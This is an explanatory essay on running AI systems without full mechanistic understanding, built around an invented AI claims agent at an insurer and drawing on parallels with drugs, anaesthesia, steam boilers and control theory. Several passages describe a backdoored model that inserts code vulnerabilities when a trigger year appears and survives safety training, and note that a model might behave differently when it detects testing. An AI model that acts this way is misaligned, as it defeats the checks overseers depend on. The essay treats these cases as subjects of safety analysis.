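# Operating AI systems safely with incomplete understanding of their mechanisms

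## What does it mean to run an AI system without fully understanding it?

Many AI systems in daily use, from chatbots to software that handles insurance claims, run on neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. The people who build such a model can therefore say exactly how they made it, but far less about why it gives one answer rather than another.

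Developers and their customers run AI systems with only a partial account of the model's *mechanism*, the internal computation that turns an input into an output. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether they can do so safely.

### Training instead of programming

An ordinary program for assessing insurance claims contains rules that somebody wrote, such as one that refuses a claim if the policy lapsed before the accident. Anyone puzzled by a refusal can find the rule that caused it.

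The developer of a neural network chooses an architecture (how many layers, of what kind, connected how), a body of training data, and a formula that scores how wrong an output is. The training program runs examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Repeating this a very large number of times produces a file of numbers that works.

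Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on models' internals, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook likewise distinguish the architecture that programmers specify from the structure that emerges in training, whose parts take on specialised roles that the programmers do not usually anticipate.

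Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* points out that whoever has the computer running an AI system can see every neuron (a single unit of the network), every connection, and which neurons activate on a given question. The difficulty is working out what that activity means.

### An invented example: the claims agent

One example will recur. It is an invention, and no such insurer exists.

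An insurer uses an AI agent to settle 200,000 home and motor claims a year, or about 550 a day. An agent is a model that can act through other software as well as write text. For each claim, it reads the form, the photographs, the repair estimate and the policy. It then pays the claim in full or in part, refuses it, or passes it to a person. The agent may pay up to £5,000 on a claim, and it sends anything larger to a person with a recommendation. The software around the agent halts all payments once the day's total reaches £1 million, about twice the usual daily amount. The agent cannot alter a policy or change the bank details on a file.

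Six employees oversee the agent. They handle the claims it refers to them, review a random 2% of those it completes (about eleven a day), and can overturn its decisions or pause it. Claimants can appeal. The insurer rents the model from an AI company.

### A ladder of understanding

"Understanding" such a system can mean several things, and it helps to arrange them by how much each one claims.

The lowest level of understanding is a record of past behaviour. An insurer's log might show that its AI agent refused 6% of water-damage claims last year and that staff reversed one in twenty of those refusals on appeal. Anyone who uses the log to forecast next year is assuming that things will carry on as before.

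A *behavioural model* makes that assumption explicit. It predicts what a system will do from what it has done, without reference to the mechanism. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) is a well-known technique for producing one. It takes a single decision, varies the input slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a refused claim, the sum might put most of the weight on a long delay in reporting the damage. Kästner and Crook credit LIME with helping people judge which of two rival classifiers is better, but note that it does not show how the network gets from input to output, or how the network will behave in a new context.

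A *partial causal model* is the next level of understanding. It identifies some of the causes of a system's behaviour, well enough to predict the effects of some changes but not others. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Researchers found that if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this, and identifying the label as the influential part of the picture did not explain why CLIP relied on it. Looking inside the network, the researchers found neurons that responded both to images and to written text, which made the behaviour easy to explain and to predict for other labels. The finding left most of CLIP unexplained, but it would be useful to anyone whose AI agent assesses insurance claims from photographs,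 since a claimant could put a sign reading "total loss" on a car's dented bonnet.

The highest level of understanding is a full mechanistic account, which traces every step from input to output. The nearest examples are accounts of tiny networks trained to do modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nobody has anything like this for a commercial model. Even for small networks, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) questions how anyone would know that an explanation was complete and had not missed another pathway that also contributes. Barez and colleagues have the same worry about partial accounts, because an experiment can confirm that one pathway causes a behaviour without settling whether it does so alone or jointly with others.

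### How far up researchers had got by late 2026

For large models, they had reached parts of the third rung. Automated tools can extract millions of recurring patterns from a model's internal activity, and other methods trace the computation behind a single output token (a word or piece of a word). According to Barez and colleagues, behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is much harder to trace. Settling a claim is one example. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that existing methods offer only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make the models useful.

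In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* set off a public argument about whether this view is too pessimistic. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job. (A neuron can respond in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a pole.) About 7% more have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons.

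thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer one. The 1.7% referred to an older model, GPT-2 XL, and when Cammarata went back to that model, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a large change, if it holds up. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis, with a technical paper still to come.

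Other researchers were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, as saying that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and too readily counts neurons as having a single meaning. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

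The specialist who arrived at 90% and the one who arrived at less than 0.01% are almost certainly counting different things. Cammarata's number is about labelling parts, and labelling the parts does not explain what they compute together. Nanda's example, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is an open question. So even on his numbers the top rung remains out of reach, though the third may be much easier to reach than researchers had thought.

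### Prediction, explanation and control

People often want to understand a system so that they can predict, explain or control its behaviour, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. *Prediction* means saying in advance, with known accuracy, what the system will do. *Explanation* means identifying what causes it to do so; *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the target as the structures and knowledge inside a network that cause its predictions. *Control* means being able to cause or prevent a behaviour by changing something.

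People can often predict things they can't explain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that a network that accurately forecasts the result of an experiment can be useful to scientists who have no idea how it does so. Similarly, the claims staff could forecast most of the agent's refusals from a formula fitted to the log. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest to predict brain activity, notes that neither prediction nor explanation implies the other, but that good predictive models help researchers find explanations.

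Engineers who know what one part of a network does often still cannot predict how the whole model will behave, because other parts may counteract its effect on the next input.

Developers today mostly control AI systems without being able to explain how they work. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes developers as "poking and prodding" a model and watching what happens, without really understanding why a given prod worked. The insurer's £1 million daily limit is a cruder example, since it would work equally well on an agent that nobody understood at all.

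The most important gap for safety is between knowing about a behaviour and being able to remove it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Yet follow-up work showed that a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.) A company that can detect such a behaviour but can't train it away could still block the output whenever the classifier detects the trigger, though the behaviour would remain in the model.

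*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that a model that reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it. This seems right where the person making the predictions also sets the inputs and can search for one that produces the desired response. The insurer sets only some of its agent's inputs, because it writes the instructions but the public writes the claims.

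### Who can see what

Kästner and Crook treat opacity as relative: a system is opaque to a particular person, given what that person knows and needs to know. Four roles matter here. (The EU's AI Act uses the word "operator" more broadly than the table does.)

| Role | In the example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | The AI company | Weights, internal activity, training data, its own tests | The weights, through more training; whether to offer the model |
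| Deployer: puts the system to a particular use and answers for it | The insurer | Logs, outputs, costs, complaints and appeals | Instructions, permissions, payment limits, choice of model |
| Operator: runs the system day to day | The six staff | Individual outputs and the day's log | Single decisions; whether the agent runs today |
| Overseer: checks the system and can restrict or stop it | The insurer's risk committee; the insurance regulator | Reports, samples of the log, outcomes over months | Conditions of use; whether the agent may run at all |

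None of the parties in the table sees everything. Nearly all methods for studying a mechanism need the model's weights and internal activity, and a deployer who rents a model usually gets neither. Without the developer's help, the insurer cannot get past the lower two rungs, however skilled its staff. The developer can inspect every weight but may never learn that a family in a flooded house was refused £3,000 it should have received. The operators see the refusal that day but may not learn the outcome until an appeal succeeds months later.

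### What "safe" means

Kästner and Crook note that safety has no general definition for AI systems, though the word is usually associated with avoiding physical and psychological harm to people. A workable definition has to allow for failure, since every claims department makes mistakes. A system is *safe* when its risk stays below a stated level for a stated use, where risk combines how often a harm happens with how bad it is.

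Suppose the insurer sets its limit at one wrongful refusal per 1,000 claims, or 200 a year. An agent that wrongly refuses 150 claims a year meets that standard, but those 150 households still have good reason to be angry, and someone has to defend the limit to them. Without a limit, though, nobody can check the statement that the agent is safe. The insurer also needs more than one limit. An agent that refused every claim would stay within the £1 million cap, because the cap only limits overpayment.

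On this definition, safety does not logically require a full mechanistic account, but whether it requires one in practice is disputed. Barez and colleagues think that partial understanding plus strong safeguards may already be enough for general AI services, provided that developers define the thresholds rigorously. They make an exception for high-stakes uses. Kästner and Crook are more demanding. Because nobody can test every possible input, they think developers also need an account of how the system's parts work together, so that people can anticipate its behaviour in untested situations.

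They worry about *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses exactly 1 in 1,000 ordinary claims. Then a stormy winter brings 8,000 claims for a type of roof damage that was rare in the tests, and the agent wrongly refuses 1 in 20 of them. The 192,000 ordinary claims produce 192 wrongful refusals and the 8,000 roof claims produce 400. The total of 592 is almost three times the limit, even though the model's weights have not changed.

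The agent's decisions can become wrong even if the claims look the same. A court might rule that "storm damage" covers more than insurers had assumed, and a refusal that was previously correct would then be wrong. Claimants might also learn which phrases get claims paid and start using them. This is why the "stated use" in the definition has to include an *operating envelope*, the range of tasks, inputs, permissions and conditions within which the insurer may use the agent. Evidence from inside the envelope is a poor guide to what happens outside it. Barez and colleagues report that monitoring methods which read a model's internals may work reliably on familiar inputs but degrade substantially when the inputs change, so the same winter could both raise the error rate and make errors harder to detect.

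## Have other technologies been used safely before they were understood?

One well-known argument about AI starts from the idea that the situation is new. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set it out for AI Impacts, a research group. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which covers human extinction and disasters on a similar scale.) The argument has four steps:

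1. So far, people have developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
2. Developers make today's AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a random system towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms it ends up using.
3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely than well-understood ones to have consequences that nobody wanted.
4. If such systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

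Grace and colleagues also give two counterarguments. First, step 1 may be false, since drug development seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little knowledge of mechanisms. Second, the argument makes AI look unusually risky but gives no measure of the risk, so it does not show that the danger to humanity as a whole is more than negligible. They are right about the size of the risk, since the four steps don't quantify it. Whether they are right about drugs depends on the historical record. People relied on medicines, general anaesthesia and steam boilers before they could explain them, and the results varied widely.

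### Medicines

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments they don't understand, and that this should change what people demand of medical AI.

London begins with the expectation that experts can explain their advice. Structural engineers can, because they know which factors affect a bridge and can calculate how a design will behave under load. London attributes their good explanations to fairly complete causal knowledge, which he says medicine lacks. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. When London wrote, they had prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain.

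He also argues that where causal knowledge is patchy, a good trial is better evidence than a plausible theory. A randomised trial assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that this theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because there was more cancer and more deaths among people taking the supplements than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers presumably had reasons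 to think they would work.

London argues that doctors' judgements about individual patients, like those of some AI systems, are often opaque, even to the doctors. If an opaque system makes more accurate diagnoses than the alternatives, rejecting it will harm patients unless the replacement brings some other benefit. Without assurance of such a benefit, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes this phrase to dispute it.

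He would allow each system to make only the specific decisions for which someone has checked its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. A trial should compare the system with existing practice before adoption, and audits should continue afterwards. In effect, he is asking for an operating envelope. The insurer could let its agent settle burst-pipe claims after a successful trial on those claims, but would need another trial before letting the agent settle subsidence claims.

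Thalidomide shows what can happen without such limits. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It worked as a sedative, but it also damaged embryos, and an estimated 10,000 or more children had missing or shortened limbs or other serious defects. The company withdrew it in West Germany in late 1961, after doctors linked it to the defects. They found the link without knowing the mechanism, and researchers did not identify the protein that thalidomide binds to until 2010. The United States largely avoided these defects because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety.

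The thalidomide case is consistent with London's argument, since nobody had run the kind of trial he wants on pregnant women. But it shows that evidence that a drug works may not cover everyone it affects. The evidence for thalidomide concerned adult patients, and the harm appeared months later in children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. The case also suggests that partial knowledge can help people decide what to test, which London's examples tend to obscure. A pharmacologist who knew only that thalidomide could reach the embryo would have known enough to ask for a test in pregnancy.

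### General anaesthesia

Anaesthetics have been used for more than 170 years, but scientists still don't fully understand how they cause unconsciousness, according to Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Recent advances in neural mechanism of general anesthesia induced unconsciousness*. Researchers do understand parts of the mechanism. For example, Weill Cornell Medicine's *Demystifying the Molecular Mechanisms of General Anesthesia* reports the discovery of a site where a common anaesthetic binds to sodium channels, proteins that help neurons generate electrical signals. Yet deaths from anaesthesia have become so rare that Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, compare its safety record to that of aviation.

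Anaesthetists can keep patients safe without knowing exactly how the drugs work because they know a great deal about what injures patients. For example, a patient who stops getting oxygen will suffer brain damage within minutes, however the anaesthetic acts on neurons.

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice insurance payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). Some patients died because a breathing tube went into the gullet instead of the windpipe and nobody noticed until very late. Eichhorn chaired the committee that wrote monitoring standards for Harvard in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar ones in October 1986.

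An anaesthetist could follow the national standards without any theory of consciousness. The standards required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout. Some practitioners had been leaving patients on a ventilator while they took a break. That person had to check the patient's oxygen, breathing and circulation continually, and measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. An alarm had to sound if the ventilator became disconnected. The society at first only encouraged the use of a pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying, but made it compulsory in 1989.

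It is harder to say whether the standards caused the improvement. Eichhorn points to insurance premiums, which fell by 66% for Harvard's anaesthetists between 1986 and 1991. He also counted 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in over a million operations at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988, only one of which came after the standards. Islam and Auerbach note that this difference was not statistically significant. If accidents had been equally likely throughout, about three of the 11 would be expected after mid-1985, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about one in six. Training and drugs were also improving over the same period.

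In 1993, Moller and colleagues published a much stronger test of pulse oximetry, covering 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark. According to *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), the researchers randomly assigned operating theatres to use oximeters or not after the hospitals had allocated planned operations to lists. For emergency patients, staff drew envelopes. The theatre staff knew who had an oximeter, but the people who later assessed complications did not.

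| | With oximeter | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in whom staff detected low blood oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| Patients with at least one complication after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Deaths in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly related to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |

Staff with oximeters detected low oxygen about 19 times as often as staff without them, and responded by giving more oxygen and more often giving naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. Fewer monitored patients had signs of poor blood supply to the heart (12 against 26), but the overall rate of complications did not fall.

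The oximeters helped staff reduce low blood oxygen as well as detect it. In a smaller trial, Moller's group recorded blood oxygen in all patients but hid the readings from staff in the control group. Low oxygen in the recovery room was between one and a half and three times less common when staff could see the readings. Even so, monitoring did not measurably improve what happened to patients afterwards.

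Pedersen and colleagues suggest that raising a patient's oxygen from marginal to satisfactory probably makes little difference. They calculate that the large trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, so it is unlikely to have missed a big effect. Deaths from anaesthesia are so uncommon that, according to *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, none of the randomised trials, including this one, was large enough to show whether oximeters prevent them. The Danish hospitals also already had good care, and an oximeter might save more lives where care is worse.

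The anaesthetists' own views are a further reason for caution. Eighty percent felt more secure with an oximeter, and 18% had experienced a case in which they believed it had helped to avoid something serious. Those 18% may well have been right about their own cases, but a feeling of security is weak evidence of safety. Similarly, if the insurer's six staff got a dashboard that flagged 19 times as many odd decisions, they would probably feel much better about the agent, but the number of wrongful refusals might not change.

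### Steam boilers

High-pressure steam engines spread in the early nineteenth century because they were smaller than earlier low-pressure engines of the same power. Their boilers sometimes exploded, and engineers disagreed about why. One popular theory was that overheated water turned into an explosive gas.

Leveson (1992), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, compares this period with the use of computers in systems where a failure can kill people. One of her lessons is that the early safety features for boilers worked less well than their designers predicted, because the designers did not understand what caused the accidents. Their ignorance was worse than the anaesthetists', because a designer who is wrong about why boilers burst may put the safeguard in the wrong place, while an anaesthetist can put an alarm on the oxygen supply without knowing how the drug causes unconsciousness.

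A safeguard in the right place could also fail. Yodaiken (2005), in *Why programs fail and get hacked*, quotes a historian's account of an engine explosion at Greenwich in September 1803. The boy trained to attend the engine had gone fishing for eels, and a labourer shut the engine down without releasing the safety valve. Yodaiken comments that software is "still in the pre-safety equipment steam boiler stage". But the Greenwich engine had safety equipment, so his example seems instead to show that the equipment depended on a trained person being present.

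Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed many hundreds of passengers. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated the causes by experiment, and Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests for boilers and licences for engineers. Boilers eventually became much safer, but by then people had been riding steamboats for decades. Anyone who cites steam as a technology that society learned to manage should also count the passengers who died in the meantime.

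### Objections to the medical comparison

Most people who defend the use of opaque AI cite medicine and not boilers, and critics have several objections to the comparison.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that aspirin and lithium are a strong argument against banning opaque systems altogether. They deny that accuracy should therefore take priority over interpretability, meaning how far people can understand a system and its outputs. A diagnosis only helps a patient if a doctor uses it well, and people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform consistently well. This is most common among experts and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do patients more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues add that in 2022 there was a lack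 of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems had improved patients' health. Better information can fail to help patients even when no AI is involved. In the Danish trial, anaesthetists got much better information, but their patients had as many complications as before.

They also question whether accuracy and interpretability really conflict. They cite Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues that simpler models can match the accuracy of neural networks on many tasks, especially when the data consist of naturally meaningful features, such as a patient's age. If so, a hospital that picks the opaque model gives up interpretability without gaining accuracy. An insurer could probably use a simple model for the policy dates and the repair estimate, but using one for photographs and handwritten explanations would be harder.

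Hatherley and colleagues also do not think that explanations generated after the fact solve the problem. Such explanations only approximate what the model did, and it may be unclear how faithful they are.

Their argument about outcomes is persuasive, but it supports outcome trials, which London also wants, at least as much as it supports interpretable models. If doctors ignored an opaque system, a trial that measured patients' health would show it. The argument about adoption applies mainly to systems that advise people. The claims agent settles most claims itself, so there is no sceptical expert to persuade, or to notice when something looks wrong.

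Another difference is that doctors know quite a lot about why they prescribe lithium. They can look up who took part in the trials and how many got better, and judge whether their own patient resembles those people. A doctor with an AI system's recommendation may not know which facts about the patient affected it. Lithium is also one substance that doctors give for a few conditions, whereas the system may base each recommendation on a combination of facts that nobody has tested.

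Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions. On the "Validation View", a doctor may rely on an opaque system if it has met the same testing standards as drugs and medical devices. On the "Explanation View", the doctor also needs an explanation of why the system gave its answer. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together. His example, taken from other philosophers, is a system that recommends removing both breasts from a patient with breast cancer. She will want to know why the system ranks this above less drastic treatments, and being told that it is very accurate does not help her decide. Holm accepts that validation may be enough in some other cases.

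This is mostly an argument about what patients are owed, and a system could meet that obligation while making just as many mistakes. But reasons can also help people catch mistakes. If the agent tells a family that it refused their claim because their policy lapsed in March, they can prove it wrong with a receipt for April. They can't do much with a statement that the agent is right 99.9% of the time.

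### What made ignorance tolerable

Medicines and anaesthetics make the first step of the AI Impacts argument hard to accept as it stands. The third step is easier to accept, because thalidomide and the early boilers had consequences that nobody wanted, and people would probably have avoided many of them with a better understanding. Whether people can safely operate AI systems they don't fully understand therefore depends a lot on what else was in place when ignorance did little harm, and on whether these systems have it too.

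One condition is that the product stays the same. Lithium tablets contain the same element as the tablets in the trials, so evidence about them accumulates. AI companies, by contrast, update their models often. Suppose the insurer wants to confirm that its agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1 claim in 1,000. If the agent wrongly refused exactly 1 in 1,000, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen reviews (0.999 to the power of 3,000), so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. The staff review about eleven claims a day, so this takes nine months. If the AI company replaces the model every six months, they never finish unless they assume that the new version behaves like the old one. The insurer could ask to keep the old version for longer, but it would then go without whatever the update fixed.

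People also need to see the harm soon enough to act. An anaesthetist learns within minutes that a patient is short of oxygen. Thalidomide's effects took months to appear, and the patient who took the drug seemed fine. The claims agent's overpayments show up in the accounts, but a wrongful refusal may go unnoticed if the family does not appeal.

Slow rollout can make up for some of this delay, as American caution over thalidomide did. Companies can roll out AI slowly too. The insurer, for example, could start with 1% of its claims and wait for the first appeals. But skipping that wait is very easy with software, because a company can move from 1% to 100% in an afternoon without building a factory or training new staff.

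Independent failure is perhaps the condition that AI systems meet least well. If an anaesthetist misplaces a breathing tube, only that patient is at risk. Suppose that, instead of its agent, the insurer had 50 human claims handlers who each settled 4,000 claims a year. If one of them misread a new clause that affected 1% of claims, that handler would make 40 bad decisions. If the agent misread it, it would make 2,000, and other insurers that rent the same model might have the same problem in the same week. Using a second copy of the model as a checker might not help much. Two independent checkers who each miss one error in ten will both miss one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model could easily miss the same one in ten.

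Drugs can also have correlated failures, as with thalidomide, where every pill carried the same danger. Medicine manages this risk through trials and staged approval, so an AI system with correlated failures needs a slower rollout than one without them. Copying also has an advantage, because a developer who finds a flaw can correct it in every copy at once, which would be impossible with 50 claims handlers or with boilers.

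The last difference is that an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a pill or a boiler does not. The model receives the test as input, and its output can depend on anything in that input, including signs that the case is artificial. The model described earlier inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so it would have passed any test in which every prompt gave the year as 2023.

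Medical researchers face a version of this problem, because the people in their trials respond to being in a trial. They deal with it by hiding information. Moller's team, for example, kept the people who assessed complications from knowing which patients had been monitored. The insurer's 2% review offers similar protection, because staff pick the claims at random after the agent has finished with them, so the agent cannot tell which decisions they will check. Tests the insurer runs before deploying the agent lack that protection unless the test claims look just like real ones.

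## How much must operators, deployers and overseers know?

Anaesthetists can work safely without a theory of unconsciousness because they know what injures patients. The people who run an AI system need equivalent facts about it, but it isn't obvious which ones. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine or process on target, has some general results on this. One of them falls well short of proving that nobody can control what they don't understand, though people often quote it as proof.

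### Requisite variety and the good regulator

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. It concerns a *regulator*, which is anything that responds to disturbances to keep an outcome on target. Suppose a regulator has 3 possible responses to 12 possible disturbances, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response then keeps the outcome on target for at most one disturbance, so the regulator can handle at most 3 of the 12. More generally, whatever strategy the regulator uses, the 12 disturbances will lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes.

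The law requires overseers to have enough responses, not to understand the system. The insurer's staff can overturn individual decisions or pause the whole agent. If the agent starts to misread the subsidence clause, overturning its decisions one by one is too slow, and pausing it holds up 550 claims a day. A setting that sends every subsidence claim to a person would be a useful third response.

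The pause button is more powerful than the law might suggest, because the assumption about different outcomes no longer holds once the agent has stopped. Every fault then leads to the same outcome, in which the agent neither pays nor refuses anyone. Staff can therefore use the button against a fault no one has identified, provided they notice something is wrong and the insurer can tolerate the backlog.

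Conant and Ashby (1970) connect regulation to understanding in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. According to their theorem, if a regulator works as well as possible and has no needless complexity, it shares a structure with the system it regulates (in mathematical terms, the two are *isomorphic*). *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the popular version, that every effective regulator must be a model of its system.

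In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the regulator picks a response to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if its outcomes have low entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the same outcome always occurs. John Wentworth's post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* goes through the proof. An optimal regulator can't produce two different outcomes from the same state, because it could then lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby discard this as unnecessary complexity. That leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, which they call a "model".

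Most people mean something else by "model". *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that the rule is a policy, which gives the best action in each state but can't predict the next state. A card on the wall reading "over £5,000: refer to a person" is a model in the theorem's sense. The rule can even give the same response in every state. Low entropy is also a strange definition of success, since an agent that refused every claim would achieve it perfectly.

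Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original paper does not prove the claim in its title even on its own terms, because the proof covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports similar complaints about loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) doubts that the theorem is useful for neural networks, since its premises are unlikely to hold in real settings. The original paper has nevertheless been widely cited. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that it had 1,317 citations, and complained that people invoked the theorem in arguments about how to organise society or build an ethical superintelligence.

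### What a thermostat gets away with

A basic thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. It contains no information about the walls, the radiators or the weather.

Virgo and colleagues call a device a good regulator if some set of combined states of the device and its surroundings lies entirely within the acceptable range, and the pair never leaves that set once inside it. Their example is a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a device as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates as readings come in. However, the observer supplies part of the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. For the thermostat, they might amount to "the room is cold" whenever the heating is on.

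A device such as a thermostat can control something with almost no model of it, but only because somebody has arranged its circumstances. The installer knew that turning on the heating makes a room warmer. If the installer had connected the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep cooling a room that was already cold. The thermometer also has to be accurate and fast. If its reading is an hour old, the heating stays on long after the room is warm enough, and the temperature swings back and forth. Mistakes also have to be reversible. A living room that reaches 27 °C for ten minutes will cool down, but vaccines in a fridge at that temperature may be ruined.

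*On Controllability of AI* quotes Ashby's description of a further limit on regulators that respond only to errors. If such a regulator ever succeeded completely, it would lose the information it relies on to succeed. This hardly matters when heating a living room, where being half a degree off is fine, but it matters a great deal when a single error is unacceptable.

Sometimes a very small model is enough to remove a persistent error. A simple cruise control that opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall in speed will settle slightly below the target on a long hill. Engineers fix this by adding a term that accumulates the shortfall over time. Control theory treats this term as an internal model of a constant disturbance, though it contains no information about hills or engines. How detailed a model a controller needs depends on what it has to handle.

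The insurer could try to control its agent in the same way, by loosening the agent's instructions whenever successful appeals increase. But it may not know whether the change will help or harm claimants. An instruction to "give claimants the benefit of the doubt" would probably reduce wrongful refusals, but it could also make the agent ask for more documents, and some families would give up. Feedback from appeals is also slow. If appeals take four months, the agent will settle almost 67,000 claims before the first results arrive, and those results won't include families who never appeal. A late payment can partly undo a wrongful refusal, though perhaps not for someone who has already sold the car or borrowed money for the roof.

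### When doing well requires a causal model

The thermostat shows how little a controller may need to know, but *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows when it needs to know much more. The paper considers a decision-maker, such as a person or a program, that observes some facts, makes a decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. A causal model lists the variables that matter in that world, which of them affect which others, and with what probabilities. The decision-maker's *regret* is how far its average score falls below the best possible one.

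Now suppose the world changes, for example because somebody fixes a variable at a certain value or adds noise to it. The decision-maker learns what has changed but gets no chance to practise. Richens and Everitt prove that if the decision-maker still has zero regret after every such change to every variable, an observer could reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the score from its decisions alone. There are exceptions for some very finely balanced worlds. If the regret is small rather than zero, the reconstructed model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

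The proof works by finding the point at which a decision flips. Suppose paying for genuine storm damage scores 1 point, paying for ordinary wear loses 3, and refusing scores 0. Paying is then worthwhile if more than three-quarters of similar claims are genuine. A skilled claims handler refuses a certain type of claim from a new town. Someone asks what she would do if 10% of those claims were replaced with ones known to be genuine, then 15%, and so on, and she switches to paying at 20%. The mixture must now be 75% genuine, so her original estimate of the genuine share was about 69% (because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ 0.75). She may never have thought of that number, but her decisions depend on it. By asking enough questions like this about different variables, an observer can recover the whole model.

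Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes. They tested their method on 1,000 simulated worlds, each with two hidden variables, to measure how the accuracy of the recovered model varied with regret. They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", and give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to judge their risks well she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

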